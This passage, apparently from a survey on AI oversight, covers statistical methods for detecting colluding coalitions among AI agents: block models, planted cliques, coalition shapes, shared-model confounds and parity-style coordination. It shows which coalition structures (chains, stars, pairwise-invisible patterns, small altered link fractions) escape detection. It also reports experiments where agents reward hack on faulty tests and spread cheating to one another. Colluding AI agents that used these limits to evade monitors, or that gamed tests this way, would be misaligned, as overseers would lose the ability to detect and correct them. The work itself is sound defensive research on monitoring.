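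None of the block-model results above depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Refuting it would therefore not change the evidence for hardness here. Carpentier and colleagues note that worst-case notions of hardness do not suit random networks, where a method only has to work on typical cases.

In a sparse network of n agents with a fixed number q of groups, an overseer can write the requirements on group sizes and link counts as a 3-SAT formula whose length is proportional to n. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n, would in principle solve this formula in far fewer steps than it takes to try all of the roughly q^n groupings when n is large. This speedup follows from a standard translation into 3-SAT and does not appear in the papers on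 block models. It does not provide a polynomial-time method, and it is compatible with the low-degree results, which suggest only that the running time must exceed e^(n^c) for some small c.

### Exhaustive search in small fleets

In a small fleet, the overseer can try every grouping. The table shows how many groupings there are when all groups have the same size.

| Agents | Two equal groups | Five equal groups |
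|---|---|---|
| 10 | 126 | 945 |
| 20 | 92,378 | 2.5 billion |
| 30 | 78 million | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 40 | 69 billion | 6.4 × 10^22 |

For 20 agents in two groups of ten, scoring every split means adding up 190 pair scores 92,378 times. An ordinary computer can do these roughly 18 million additions in less than a second. Five groups of four are also manageable. With 30 agents in five groups, listing every grouping is no longer practical. However, the hardness results concern very large populations, so they do not imply that a more efficient search would fail at this size.

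Listing every grouping also lets the overseer calculate the probability that any two agents belong together, by averaging over all groupings, weighted by how well each fits. This average predicts which pairs share a group better than the single most likely grouping does. Ghandali compared the two on networks of 12 agents in three groups of four, which allow 5,775 groupings. At λ = 0.6, the most likely grouping had a mean squared error of 0.064, compared with 0.041 for the average. At λ = 0.3, its error was 0.295, worse than the 0.198 from ignoring the links. If the model is correct, the average cannot do worse than ignoring the links.

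Exhaustive search will also find an apparently good split in pure noise. If 20 agents have independent, normally distributed pair scores and no coalitions, the best of the 92,378 splits will typically score about four standard deviations above an average one. The overseer should therefore compare the best split with the best splits found after shuffling the scores among the pairs.

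## Finding one small coalition in a large population

An overseer is more likely to face a few colluders among many independent agents than a fleet that splits into groups. In the first case, almost every pair score is noise. If 10 of 1,000 agents collude, only 45 of the 499,500 pairs consist of two colluders.

Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015), in *Recovering a Hidden Community Beyond the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, define the standard model for links, the planted dense subgraph. A coalition of k agents hides in a population of n. Two agents form a link with probability p if both belong to the coalition, and with a lower probability q otherwise. (In this section q is a probability, not the number of groups.)

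If the overseer has a graded score for every pair, the corresponding model is a matrix of independent normal scores with a standard deviation of 1. A score has mean δ if both agents are colluders and mean zero otherwise. If the colluders were listed first, the scores with mean δ would fill a k-by-k block in one corner of the matrix, but the overseer sees the agents in an arbitrary order.

### Three tests for a raised block

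The simplest test adds up all the scores. A coalition raises the total by δ·k(k − 1)/2 on average, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about n/√2. The two are equal when δ is about √2·n/k². To keep both false alarms and misses at 5%, the rise has to be 3.3 times the standard deviation.

The second test looks at the leading eigenvector. The block has an eigenvalue of about kδ, which stands out from the noise only if it exceeds √n, by the same calculation as for two groups. The condition is therefore

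δ > √n/k.

The third test is a scan, which adds up the scores inside every possible set of k agents and keeps the highest total. Let M be the number of such sets. If there is no coalition, the highest of the M totals is at most about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above zero. The coalition's own total is δ·√(k(k − 1)/2) standard deviations above zero on average, so it stands out when

δ > 2√(ln M / (k(k − 1))).

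Since ln M is about k(ln(n/k) + 1), the required shift is of order √(log(n/k)/k). The table applies these formulas to 1,000 agents.

| Colluders | Shift for the sum (5% errors) | Shift for the eigenvector | Shift for the scan | Sets to scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 3.2 | 1.55 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| 30 | 5.3 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 2.4 × 10^57 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 6.4 × 10^139 |

Detecting ten colluders with the eigenvector requires a shift 50 times as large as the 0.063 needed to detect two equal halves of the same fleet. The scan requires half as large a shift as the eigenvector, but it would take about eight million years at a billion sets per second. Averaging scores over four times as many independent tasks would have the same effect as halving the required shift.

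With 100 colluders, exhaustive search no longer has an advantage. By these formulas, the eigenvector test needs a smaller shift than the scan once the coalition exceeds about 7% of the population. However, the eigenvector thresholds are for very large populations. Among 1,000 agents, the shift has to be roughly a quarter larger before the eigenvalue can be distinguished from random variation, so all three tests need similar shifts to detect 100 colluders.

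Another weakness of the sum is that the overseer must know the mean score of independent pairs very precisely. Thirty colluders with a shift of 1 raise the total by 435, but misjudging the mean by 0.001 changes the expected total by about 500. Such an error hardly affects the other two tests.

### Scanning small sets first

For a very small coalition, checking individual scores is fast and works better than using the leading eigenvector. Chen and Xu (2014) point out in *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Planted Problems and Submatrix Localization* that an overseer can pick out the coalition from individual scores once the squared shift δ² is of order log n. In a fleet of 1,000 without colluders, the highest score exceeds 5.2 about 5% of the time. With ten colluders and a shift of 3.7, at least one colluding pair exceeds 5.2 about 95% of the time. The eigenvector method needs a shift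 of about 4.4 for the same reliability.

Scanning sets of three agents works better still. An ordinary computer can check all 166 million of them in seconds. If nobody colludes, the chance that at least one set has an average score above 3.58 is below 5%. Ten colluders with a shift of 2.5 form 120 sets of three, and on average about four of these exceed that threshold.

Once the overseer has found three colluders, it can add up each remaining agent's scores with them. For another colluder, this sum averages 4.3 standard deviations above zero, while the highest sum among the 990 outsiders is typically about 3.2. Most of the other seven colluders therefore rank above every outsider. At this size, the gap between what is possible and what is practical is narrower than the table suggests. Larger starting sets reduce the required shift, but each additional member multiplies the number of sets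 by up to n.

The gap between exhaustive search and fast methods widens in large populations. Chen and Xu study how large a shift is needed to locate raised blocks exactly, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Below a shift of 1/√k, every method fails. Between 1/√k and √n/k, exhaustive search succeeds, but they conjecture that no polynomial-time method does. Above √n/k, a fast method succeeds by solving a convex optimization problem instead of searching over sets. It can separate several coalitions that simpler methods would confuse, but earlier studies found that averaging and thresholding do about as well as convex methods for a single coalition.

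Detecting a coalition can be easier than identifying its members. When k is well above √n, the sum of all scores reveals the coalition at a shift of order n/k², which is smaller than the √n/k needed by the eigenvector method. With 10,000 colluders among a million agents, the sum would detect a shift of 0.047 with 5% errors if the overseer knew the baseline exactly, while the eigenvector method would need a shift of 0.1. Between these two values, an overseer could be confident that a coalition exists without having a fast way to tell who belongs to it.

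### Sparse links and the factor of e

When the overseer has links instead of scores for every pair, the important quantity is

ρ = k²(p − q)² / ((n − k)q).

A colluder has about k(p − q) more links than an outsider, and an outsider's number of links has a standard deviation of about √(nq). The signal ρ is therefore roughly the square of the ratio of this difference to that standard deviation.

The Kesten–Stigum threshold for this problem is ρ = 1. Hajek and colleagues prove that a linear method based on the non-backtracking matrix finds the coalition if ρ exceeds 1, and does no better than guessing if ρ is below 1. Belief propagation succeeds when ρ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, in the sense that its number of errors becomes a vanishing fraction of the coalition's size. This is a much higher standard than beating chance. At or below 1/e, no local algorithm, meaning one that classifies each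 agent using only the network close to it, beats guessing.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agents collude, and outsiders have 20 flags each on average. The linear method needs colluders to have 4.2 extra flags each, but belief propagation needs only 2.6.

A heuristic calculation yields both thresholds. Suppose each agent has a normally distributed score summarizing the evidence against it. Let m be the squared difference between the average scores of colluders and outsiders, divided by the variance. In each round, belief propagation weights each of an agent's neighbors in proportion to how much more likely the neighbor's score is for a colluder than for an outsider. This changes m to ρe^m. The first round starts from m = 0, so it amounts to counting links and gives m = ρ.

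With ρ = 0.5, the next values of m are 0.82, 1.14, 1.56, 2.39, 5.4 and 115, so the coalition becomes unmistakable by the seventh round. With ρ = 0.3, m never rises above 0.49. m keeps growing only if ρe^m is larger than m for every m, which is true exactly when ρ exceeds 1/e. A linear method, which weights neighbors in proportion to their scores, turns m into ρm, so m grows only if ρ exceeds 1.

The theorem applies to coalitions of size n^(1 − o(1)) ≤ k ≤ o(n). The coalition's share of the population must shrink toward zero, but more slowly than any negative power of n. This range includes coalitions of n/log n agents but not those of √n agents. The ratio p/q must also stay bounded, and the number of links per agent can grow only very slowly. For coalitions that make up a fixed share of the population, Hajek and colleagues show that ranking agents by their number of links reaches the theoretical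 limits when links are dense enough.

This result is consistent with the evidence that fast methods fail below the Kesten–Stigum threshold when there is a fixed number of equal groups. In that model every agent has the same expected number of links, so link counts don't help identify the groups. When there is a single coalition, its members have more links on average than outsiders, and belief propagation can start from that difference.

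### Planted clique

Much of the evidence that small coalitions are hard to find quickly comes from the planted clique problem. Each pair among n agents is linked with probability 1/2, except that all members of a hidden clique are linked to one another. The largest clique that arises by chance has at most about 2 log₂ n members, so exhaustive search can recognize anything larger. But as of September 2026, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques whose size is a vanishing fraction of √n (Kunisky and Mao, 2026, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*). For a million agents, 2 log₂ n is about 40 and √n is 1,000.

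The √n comes from the eigenvector test. If the overseer records a link as 1 and a missing link as −1, scores for pairs that include an outsider have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for pairs within the clique are all 1. The shift δ is then 1, so the condition δ > √n/k becomes k > √n.

Exhaustive search can look for cliques slightly larger than chance would produce and then extend them, instead of trying every set of k agents. This takes time n^(O(log n)). *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Applications* (Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm, 2021) proposes that this running time is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. It is far below exponential time but still infeasible for a million agents, since n^(log₂ n) is then about 10^120.

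The evidence that the problem is hard below √n resembles the evidence for hardness in the block model. Kunisky and Mao list several broad classes of methods that provably fail below √n, including low-degree polynomials, a common form of random local search, and algorithms that use only statistical averages of the data. Results for a powerful family of convex relaxations also support hardness, but don't quite cover the whole range.

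According to Chen and Xu, researchers have shown that a fast algorithm for detecting a single raised block would also solve planted clique. If planted clique is hard and k is well above √n, no polynomial-time test can detect shifts far below n/k². Adding up all the scores is then the best fast test for whether a coalition exists, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

All of this depends on an unproved conjecture, and recent events give reason for caution. According to *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI systems refuted three widely believed hardness assumptions within about a month. One, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implied that finding a clique of size k in an arbitrary network takes roughly n^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, notes that this bound has lost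 its support but may still be true. The evidence on planted cliques, like the evidence for the block model, does not rest on that hypothesis.

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for cliques of size proportional to √n, and they are improving. The table shows Kunisky and Mao's results for randomized algorithms, applied to a million agents. The last two columns give the running time as a power of n, ignoring slower-growing factors.

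| Clique size divided by √n | Members among a million agents | Exponent before | Exponent now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 607 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.332 | 332 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.215 | 215 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.107 | 107 | 4.50 | 3.72 |
| 0.076 | 76 | 5.00 | 4.20 |

Belief propagation reaches 0.607, which is 1/√e, the planted-clique version of the threshold ρ = 1/e. To find cliques about half as large, Kunisky and Mao multiply the 1 and −1 values of the pairs in small patterns, then add up the products. These products average zero in pure noise, but all equal 1 inside the clique. Tree-shaped patterns reach 0.607, and a richer family that includes some loops reaches 0.332.

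For still smaller cliques, the algorithms guess a few members as seeds and keep only the agents linked to all of them. If the guess is right, each seed removes about half of the outsiders but almost none of the clique, so the clique becomes larger relative to the square root of the remaining population. Halving the size of the clique adds about one to the exponent of the running time.

In a fleet of 1,000 agents, lack of information limits the overseer before computing time does. The largest clique that arises by chance typically has 15 members, while 0.332√n is only about 10.

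### How a coalition's shape affects its visibility

The analysis so far assumes that every pair of colluders is equally likely to leave a trace. But if a leader instructs each follower separately, the traces connect only the leader to the followers and form a star. If agents pass a message from one to the next, the traces form a chain.

Elimelech and Huleihel (2025), in *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, analyze coalitions of any shape. Only the pairs that the shape connects have the higher link probability p, and all others have q. When p and q stay fixed as the population grows, detectability depends on just three features of the shape: its total number of links E, the largest number of links D that any one agent has in it, and the number of links per agent μ in its densest part. Roughly speaking, detection is possible when (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) exceeds the smallest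 of

n²/E², n·log n/D² and log n/μ.

Each expression corresponds to a test. The overseer can count all links, look for the agent with the most links, or scan for the densest part. The first two tests are fast, but the scan takes exponential time. The table gives the sizes at which a coalition of k agents becomes detectable, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Shape | Links in total | Most links of one agent | Links per agent in the densest part | Size needed for detection |
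|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique | k(k − 1)/2 | k − 1 | (k − 1)/2 | log n with a scan, √n with a fast test |
| Star | k − 1 | k − 1 | below 1 | √n with a fast test |
| Chain | k − 1 | 2 | below 1 | nearly the whole population, if detectable at all |

In one example, 30 of 1,000 agents collude. Colluding pairs always have a link, and other pairs have one half of the time. If all 30 collude with one another, they form a clique twice the size of any that chance would produce. If they form a star, in which one leader colludes with each of the other 29, the leader has about 514 links. Outsiders average 500, but the best-connected one has about 550, so the leader does not stand out. A leader would need about 100 followers to match that outsider. If the 30 form a chain, in which each colludes only with the next, they add about 15 links to a total of 250,000, which varies by about 350 from chance alone.

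Elimelech and Huleihel prove that in this setting, sparse shapes such as stars and chains are either undetectable by any method or detectable by one of the two fast tests, so they have no computationally hard range. A hard range can arise only if the number of links per agent in the densest part grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the coalition's size. If the fast tests miss a coalition that coordinates through few pairs, there is too little evidence for any method to detect it, and more computing time would not help.

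Sparse shapes are easier to detect when chance links are rare. Suppose each agent has a fixed average number of chance links, however large the population, and colluding pairs almost always have a link. A leader then stands out with a number of followers proportional to log n. If the average number of chance links is small enough, long chains almost never occur by chance, and a chain somewhat longer than log n is detectable. If the average is larger, a chain is detectable only with about √n links, enough to noticeably change the total number of links in the population. An overseer looking for leaders or chains therefore benefits from a strict rule for flagging pairs, as long as colluding pairs still trigger it almost every time.

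Identifying every member is harder, and it depends on a different feature of the coalition's shape. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (Huleihel, 2026) divides the coalition into layers, starting with its densest part and then repeatedly adding the agents that bring the most new links per agent. When p and q are fixed, exact recovery is possible only if even the last layer brings on the order of log n new links per agent. In a star, each follower brings only one. Even if a leader with 150 followers stands out, about 425 other agents are also linked to it by chance, and nothing in the network distinguishes them from the followers.

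A single loosely attached member is enough to rule out exact recovery. In Huleihel's example, a clique has one extra agent attached by a single link, and the overseer may be able to identify the clique but not the extra agent. Huleihel therefore also analyzes the easier goal of recovering only the first few layers. If there are several separate cliques, the smallest one determines whether the overseer can recover them all exactly.

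Limited computing time further restricts which dense shapes can be found. Huleihel proves that low-degree polynomials cannot recover the coalition, even approximately, when it has far fewer than √n links per member. For a clique, the threshold is again about √n members. A coalition can also consist of two teams whose members leave traces only with the opposite team, such as colluding buyers and sellers. Low-degree polynomials then fail if either team has far fewer than √n members, however large the other team is.

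## Shared causes, altered signals and coordination that pairs do not show

In the models so far, pair scores depend only on who colludes and on independent noise. But many honest agents run on the same base model or receive the same prompt, so they form groups without colluding. Scores that an overseer computes from the same logs also depend on one another. Some coordination leaves no trace in any pair, so scoring more pairs can't reveal it.

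### A second grouping among honest agents

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they have the same developer, the same base architecture or similar sizes. Two related Llama models agreed in 97% of these cases.

To see how this affects a search for coalitions, suppose that 100 agents form two coalitions of 50 and also run on two base models, with 50 agents on each. Let x_i be 1 or −1 depending on agent i's coalition, and y_i be 1 or −1 depending on its base model. The centered pair score is then

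(δ/2)·x_i·x_j + (γ/2)·y_i·y_j + noise,

where δ is the shift from belonging to the same coalition and γ is the shift from sharing a base model. If each coalition has 25 agents on each base model, the two patterns do not interfere. Before the correction for noise, they contribute the eigenvalues θ₁ = nδ/2 and θ₂ = nγ/2, and the leading eigenvector follows the larger one.

With δ = 0.3 and γ = 0.6, the score matrix has eigenvalues of about 21.7 and 33.3, both above the noise edge of 20. The leading eigenvector divides the agents by base model and is essentially uncorrelated with the coalitions, so an overseer who used only that eigenvector would mistake agents that share a base model for a coalition. The second eigenvector still separates the real coalitions with about 87% accuracy.

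If coalitions and base models overlap, the second eigenvector can lose this signal. Let c be the average of x_i·y_i, which is 0 for an even mix and 1 if the two divisions coincide. The smaller eigenvalue is then

½·[θ₁ + θ₂ − √((θ₁ − θ₂)² + 4c²θ₁θ₂)].

Suppose one base model runs 37 of the 50 agents in the first coalition and 13 of the 50 in the second. Then c is 0.48, and the smaller eigenvalue falls from 15 to 9.85, just below the threshold of √n = 10 for standing out from the noise. An overseer who knows which base model each agent runs can first remove the base models' pattern from the matrix. This leaves an eigenvalue of (1 − c²)θ₁, or 11.5, so the coalitions remain detectable, but only barely. If c is 1, the scores depend only on the sum of δ and γ, and no method can distinguish collusion from a shared base model.

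Even weak shared causes can hide a small coalition. If 1,000 agents are split equally between two base models, a shift of 0.1 between agents with the same model contributes an eigenvalue of 50, while 30 colluders with a shift of 1.5 contribute an eigenvalue of 45.

When the two eigenvalues are close, the leading eigenvector can mix the two divisions. *Spectral Clustering Methods for Multiplex Networks* (2017) overlays two divisions and finds settings where a split into two clusters matches neither. Dividing the agents into four groups can avoid this, but the overseer then has to work out which groups belong together. *Detectability of hierarchical communities in networks* (2020) describes a case where spectral clustering recovers four groups perfectly but cannot identify the correct pairing, because every pairing looks equally good.

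Overseers can include known shared causes in the statistical model. The *Pairwise Covariates-adjusted Block Model for Community Detection* (2018) lets the chance of a link depend on measured features of the pair, such as a shared base model, as well as on the hidden groups. But the obvious features may leave much of the similarity between agents unexplained. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines language models that judge other models' answers and finds that judges from different providers make about as many correlated errors as judges from the same provider.

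### What counts as coincidence

The overseer must also decide how much similarity to expect from honest agents. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, measured how much this choice matters for social media accounts. They used 26 labeled information operations and seven types of action, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, they tested whether the actions were closer together in time than in data with randomized times.

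They randomized the times in four ways, each preserving a different ordinary pattern. The table shows the number of combinations of operation and action type for which the theory for small coalitions predicted easy detection. The last column gives the median F1 score of a spectral method. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

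| Pattern preserved | Easy detection predicted | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Period in which the action type occurs | 84% | 0.36 |
| Period in which each account is active | 81% | 0.40 |
| Each account's dates and usual hours | 54% | 0.24 |
| Each item's rise and fall in popularity | 36% | 0.18 |

The first two baselines worked best at finding the labeled accounts, but they also flagged much ordinary synchrony as suspicious. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the benchmark favors these baselines because platforms may mostly have caught operations with unusual timing. The popularity baseline attributed much of the real coordination to popularity, and in half of the combinations it left no measurable signal.

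The same choice arises when agents answer questions. Two agents may give the same wrong answer because that answer is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates expected agreement from how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question.

### Imitation without an agreement

Agents can also become alike by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 planted agents that never did.

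On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A pair score that recorded whether two neighbors both cheated would therefore show clusters, even though the agents had made no pact. On a second problem, every agent followed the rules, so an overseer who pooled the two problems would also see cheaters clustered by task.

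A single sentence in the prompt can have a similar effect. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents who worked in teams and were not told this, four cheated. Suppose half of a fleet of 100 agents received the sentence and the two halves cheated at these rates. About 25 agents would cheat, including 22 who had received the sentence. If the overseer flagged every pair in which both agents cheated, 234 of the 300 flagged pairs would consist of two agents with the same prompt, even if no agent had seen another's work.

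Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that network records alone generally cannot distinguish three explanations for similar behavior: similar individuals formed ties, they influenced one another, or their own traits caused the behavior. Distinguishing them requires strong assumptions or data on all the relevant traits. In other experiments, Vaid could isolate influence by changing only what agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

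The German wiki incident offers no such comparison. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. So although the agents who used the board behaved alike, it is unclear how much the board influenced them.

### Scores computed from the same logs

The 300 flags in the example also violate the assumption of independence. They come from only 100 observations, one for each agent, and every cheater is automatically linked to every other. If 300 links were placed at random among 100 agents, even a group of four all linked to one another would be rare, so an overseer who saw a group of 25 might conclude that chance could not explain it.

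Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012), in *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample*, analyze a model that accounts for this dependence. The overseer records one number for each of n agents on each of m tasks. Honest agents' results are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The results of any two of the k colluders have correlation ρ. On each task, colluder i's result then has the form

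X_i = √ρ·V + √(1 − ρ)·Y_i,

where V is a hidden factor common to all colluders and Y_i is independent noise. The overseer does not need to know whether V represents a secret plan or a shared prompt, and the data cannot reveal which it is.

A natural pair score is the average of X_i·X_j over the m tasks. Its mean is ρ for two colluders and 0 for other pairs, and its standard deviation is about 1/√m, so the shift δ is about ρ√m. But the scores are not independent. If agents 1 and 2 happen to have similar results, and agents 2 and 3 do too, then agents 1 and 3 are likely to as well.

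The table compares the smallest detectable ρ with and without this dependence, ignoring constants. The first column of formulas comes from the limits for small coalitions, converted using δ = ρ√m.

| Test | Independent scores | Scores from shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | n/(k²√m) | n/(k²√m) |
| Leading eigenvector | √(n/m)/k | √(n/m)/k |
| Scan, m well above k·log n | √(log n/(km)) | √(log n/(km)) |
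| Scan, m well below k·log n | √(log n/(km)) | log n/m |

In the second row, the true covariance matrix is spiked, meaning that one eigenvalue, 1 + ρ(k − 1), stands apart from the others, which are 1 or 1 − ρ. By a standard result on such matrices, the largest eigenvalue of the measured covariance matrix stands out when ρ(k − 1) exceeds √(n/m), which is the same condition as for independent scores.

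Dependence between pair scores makes detection harder when the overseer scans for a small coalition using few tasks. Suppose a million honest agents complete 100 tasks. If the pair scores were independent, the scan formula would imply that no set of 100 agents has an average correlation above about 0.06 by chance. But for any pattern of high and low results across the tasks, the 100 agents that match it best each have a correlation of about 0.4 with it, and therefore about 0.16 with one another. An overseer who used that formula would find an apparent coalition in every honest population of this size.

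The difference is even greater with a single task. *Detection of correlations* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2011) shows that a coalition much smaller than √n is then detectable only if ρ is very close to 1. For a million agents, the overseer could compute half a trillion pair scores, but all of them would be calculated from the same million numbers.

To set a realistic alarm level, the overseer can shuffle each agent's results separately across comparable tasks and recompute all the pair scores. Shuffling the finished scores among pairs would destroy the dependence between them and make chance groups look too rare. Iannucci and colleagues shuffled finished scores to test whether the sets they found were unusually dense. With a baseline that preserved each account's usual hours, 51 combinations fell below the theoretical detection limit. The test for the spectral method was still positive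 for structure in 46 of them, though the median F1 score there was zero. Dependence between scores probably contributed, as did shared causes that the baseline did not capture.

Having few tasks can also make the search faster. Arias-Castro and colleagues propose a test that tries sets of tasks instead of sets of agents. For each set, it adds up each agent's results on those tasks and then sums the k highest totals. If the set contains tasks on which V is high, the colluders' totals rise together. With at most log₂ n tasks, or about 20 for a million agents, there are no more than n sets to try. If the number of tasks is proportional to log n and the coalition is well below √n, a test of this kind detects correlations within a constant factor of the smallest that any test can detect.

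### When some links do not follow the model

The links may also differ from those in the block model, and even removing false flags and adding correct ones can make the groups harder to recover. Moitra, Perry and Wein (2015) prove this in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* for two equal groups, where someone who knows the groups can add links inside them and remove links between them. For every average degree d above 1, there are signal strengths with dλ² above 1 at which some such change makes weak recovery impossible.

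Links between groups can be useful because following two in a row may lead back to the original group. Removing them can therefore break a chain that connects two members of the same group.

Moitra and colleagues also show that a semidefinite program can still recover the groups if dλ² exceeds some constant above 1 and *a* is greater than 20. The program assigns each pair a value between −1 and 1, subject to a consistency condition on the whole matrix, and chooses the values that best fit the links. In the true assignment, pairs within a group have the value 1 and pairs across groups have −1. Adding a link within a group or removing one between groups improves the fit of the true assignment at least as much as that of any other.

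Other results allow arbitrary changes, but only to the links of a small fraction μ of agents. In *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions*, Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2023) prove that weak recovery remains possible in polynomial time at any fixed margin above the threshold if μ is below a constant that depends on the margin. The same holds if the overseer has a normally distributed score for every pair. Earlier methods that reached the threshold could fail after changes to very few links.

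The tolerable fraction must shrink near the threshold. Losing a random fraction μ of agents reduces dλ² to (1 − μ)dλ², so if dλ² is 1.2, losing one agent in six makes recovery impossible.

The method searches for a large subset of agents whose links look like unaltered data and fits the groups to that subset. It uses a hierarchy of semidefinite programs called Sum-of-Squares, which takes polynomial time but quickly becomes impractical. The version for scores on every pair, implemented directly, would require a matrix with about 13 million rows for 100 agents.

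If any link can be altered, changing a share λ of the links is enough to make a network with two groups look like one without groups. At the Kesten–Stigum threshold, λ is 1/√d for d links per agent, which is 58% for three links, 10% for 100 and 3% for 1,000. Collecting many weak flags lowers the signal an overseer needs but makes the result more sensitive to small systematic errors.

Accurate recovery is possible under similar conditions. Ding, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms*, consider q equal groups and a fraction of agents with arbitrary links. If dλ² exceeds a constant times log q, their polynomial-time method reaches the lowest possible error rate, which is about

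e^(−(√a − √b)²/q).

It does so if the fraction of altered agents is at most about this rate. For two groups with a = 30 and b = 10, the formula gives about 7%. An earlier method with the same tolerance needed a signal that grew with the 102nd power of the number of groups. It is not known whether the log q factor is necessary, even when all the links follow the model.

### Coordination that no pair shows

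If the agents' results are jointly normal, zero correlation between every pair means all agents are independent. Without this assumption, agents can coordinate perfectly while every pair looks independent.

Suppose three agents each decide whether to bid in an auction, the number of bids is always even, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely.

| Probability | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
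|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | passes | passes | passes |
| 25% | bids | bids | passes |
| 25% | bids | passes | bids |
| 25% | passes | bids | bids |

Each of the three agents bids half of the time. For any two agents, all four combinations of bidding and passing occur equally often, as they would if the two decided independently. But any two agents' decisions determine the third's. No method that uses only pairwise statistics can detect this pattern, even with unlimited data.

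The overseer can detect it by recording a bid as −1 and a pass as 1, then multiplying the three values. In this example the product is always 1. For three independent agents who each bid half the time, the product is 1 in only half of the auctions on average, so the probability that it is 1 in all T auctions is 2^(−T). A fleet of 1,000 agents contains about 166 million sets of three, so the overseer needs 32 auctions to keep the chance of any false match below 5%. For 100 agents, 22 auctions are enough.

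Noisy coordination takes longer to detect. If the product averages only 0.2, the overseer needs about 1,500 auctions to find the three agents with 95% probability while keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5%. Finding a pair with a correlation of 0.2 in the same fleet would take about 1,200. The overseer needs a similar number of auctions in both cases, but there are 333 times as many triples to check as pairs.

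A million agents form about 1.7 × 10^17 triples, too many for an ordinary computer to check. Checking a random sample of triples would rarely find a small coalition. Ten colluders among 1,000 agents account for one pair in 11,100, but only one triple in 1.4 million.

The same pattern can involve more agents. If the number of bids among ten agents is always even and their decisions are otherwise random, any nine of them look independent. A fleet of 1,000 has too many sets of ten to check one by one, but an exact rule like this is still easy to find. Each auction gives one linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can identify the set from slightly more than 1,000 auctions. If the rule fails in even a small fixed share of auctions, this method stops working, because elimination combines many equations and their errors accumulate.

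## Extra evidence that lowers the required signal

An overseer often has more evidence than one set of pair scores. It may have measurements of individual agents or logs from many days, or it may know a few coalition members from an earlier investigation. It can often also choose which pairs to compare. All of these lower the signal it needs per pair, and some remove the threshold altogether.

### Measurements of individual agents

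Suppose the overseer records p features of each agent, such as word frequencies or how often it calls each tool. In the contextual block model, two equal groups produce random links as before, but their average features also differ. The overseer does not know which features differ. Let s be half the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations of the noise in one feature. In this notation, Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, conjectured that weak recovery is possible when

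dλ² + (n/p)s⁴ > 1

and impossible when the sum is below 1, provided n and p are both large. They proved it for networks with many links per agent. Lu and Sen (2020), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Model*, then proved it for every average degree above 1.

Two sources that are each too weak to reveal the groups can therefore reveal them together. With 1,000 agents and 500 features, the features alone reveal the groups only if the group averages are more than 1.68 standard deviations apart. If the links contribute dλ² = 0.6, which is too little by itself, the required separation falls to 1.34 standard deviations.

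Features of unknown meaning amount to another set of pair scores. The inner product of two agents' features is a pair score with a shift of about 2s²/√p. When every pair has a score, the required shift is 2/√n, and setting the two shifts equal gives (n/p)s⁴ = 1.

The two terms add because evidence can travel by either route. With links alone, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of cycles of length k is (dλ²)^k/(2k). Once there are features, each step of a cycle can follow either a link or a similarity in features. Lu and Sen's formulas give cycles with l feature steps a squared ratio of

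C(k, l) · (dλ²)^(k−l) · ((n/p)s⁴)^l / (2k),

where C(k, l) is the number of ways to choose which steps those are. By the binomial theorem, the sum over l is (dλ² + (n/p)s⁴)^k/(2k), which grows with k exactly when the combined signal exceeds 1. To recover the groups, Lu and Sen use paths that mix the two kinds of step in proportion to the evidence each provides.

Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023), in *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, extend belief propagation to this model and conjecture that no other fast method is more accurate. Their algorithm can process 30,000 agents in about a minute on one processor core. Graph neural networks, a common machine-learning tool for such data, were considerably less accurate.

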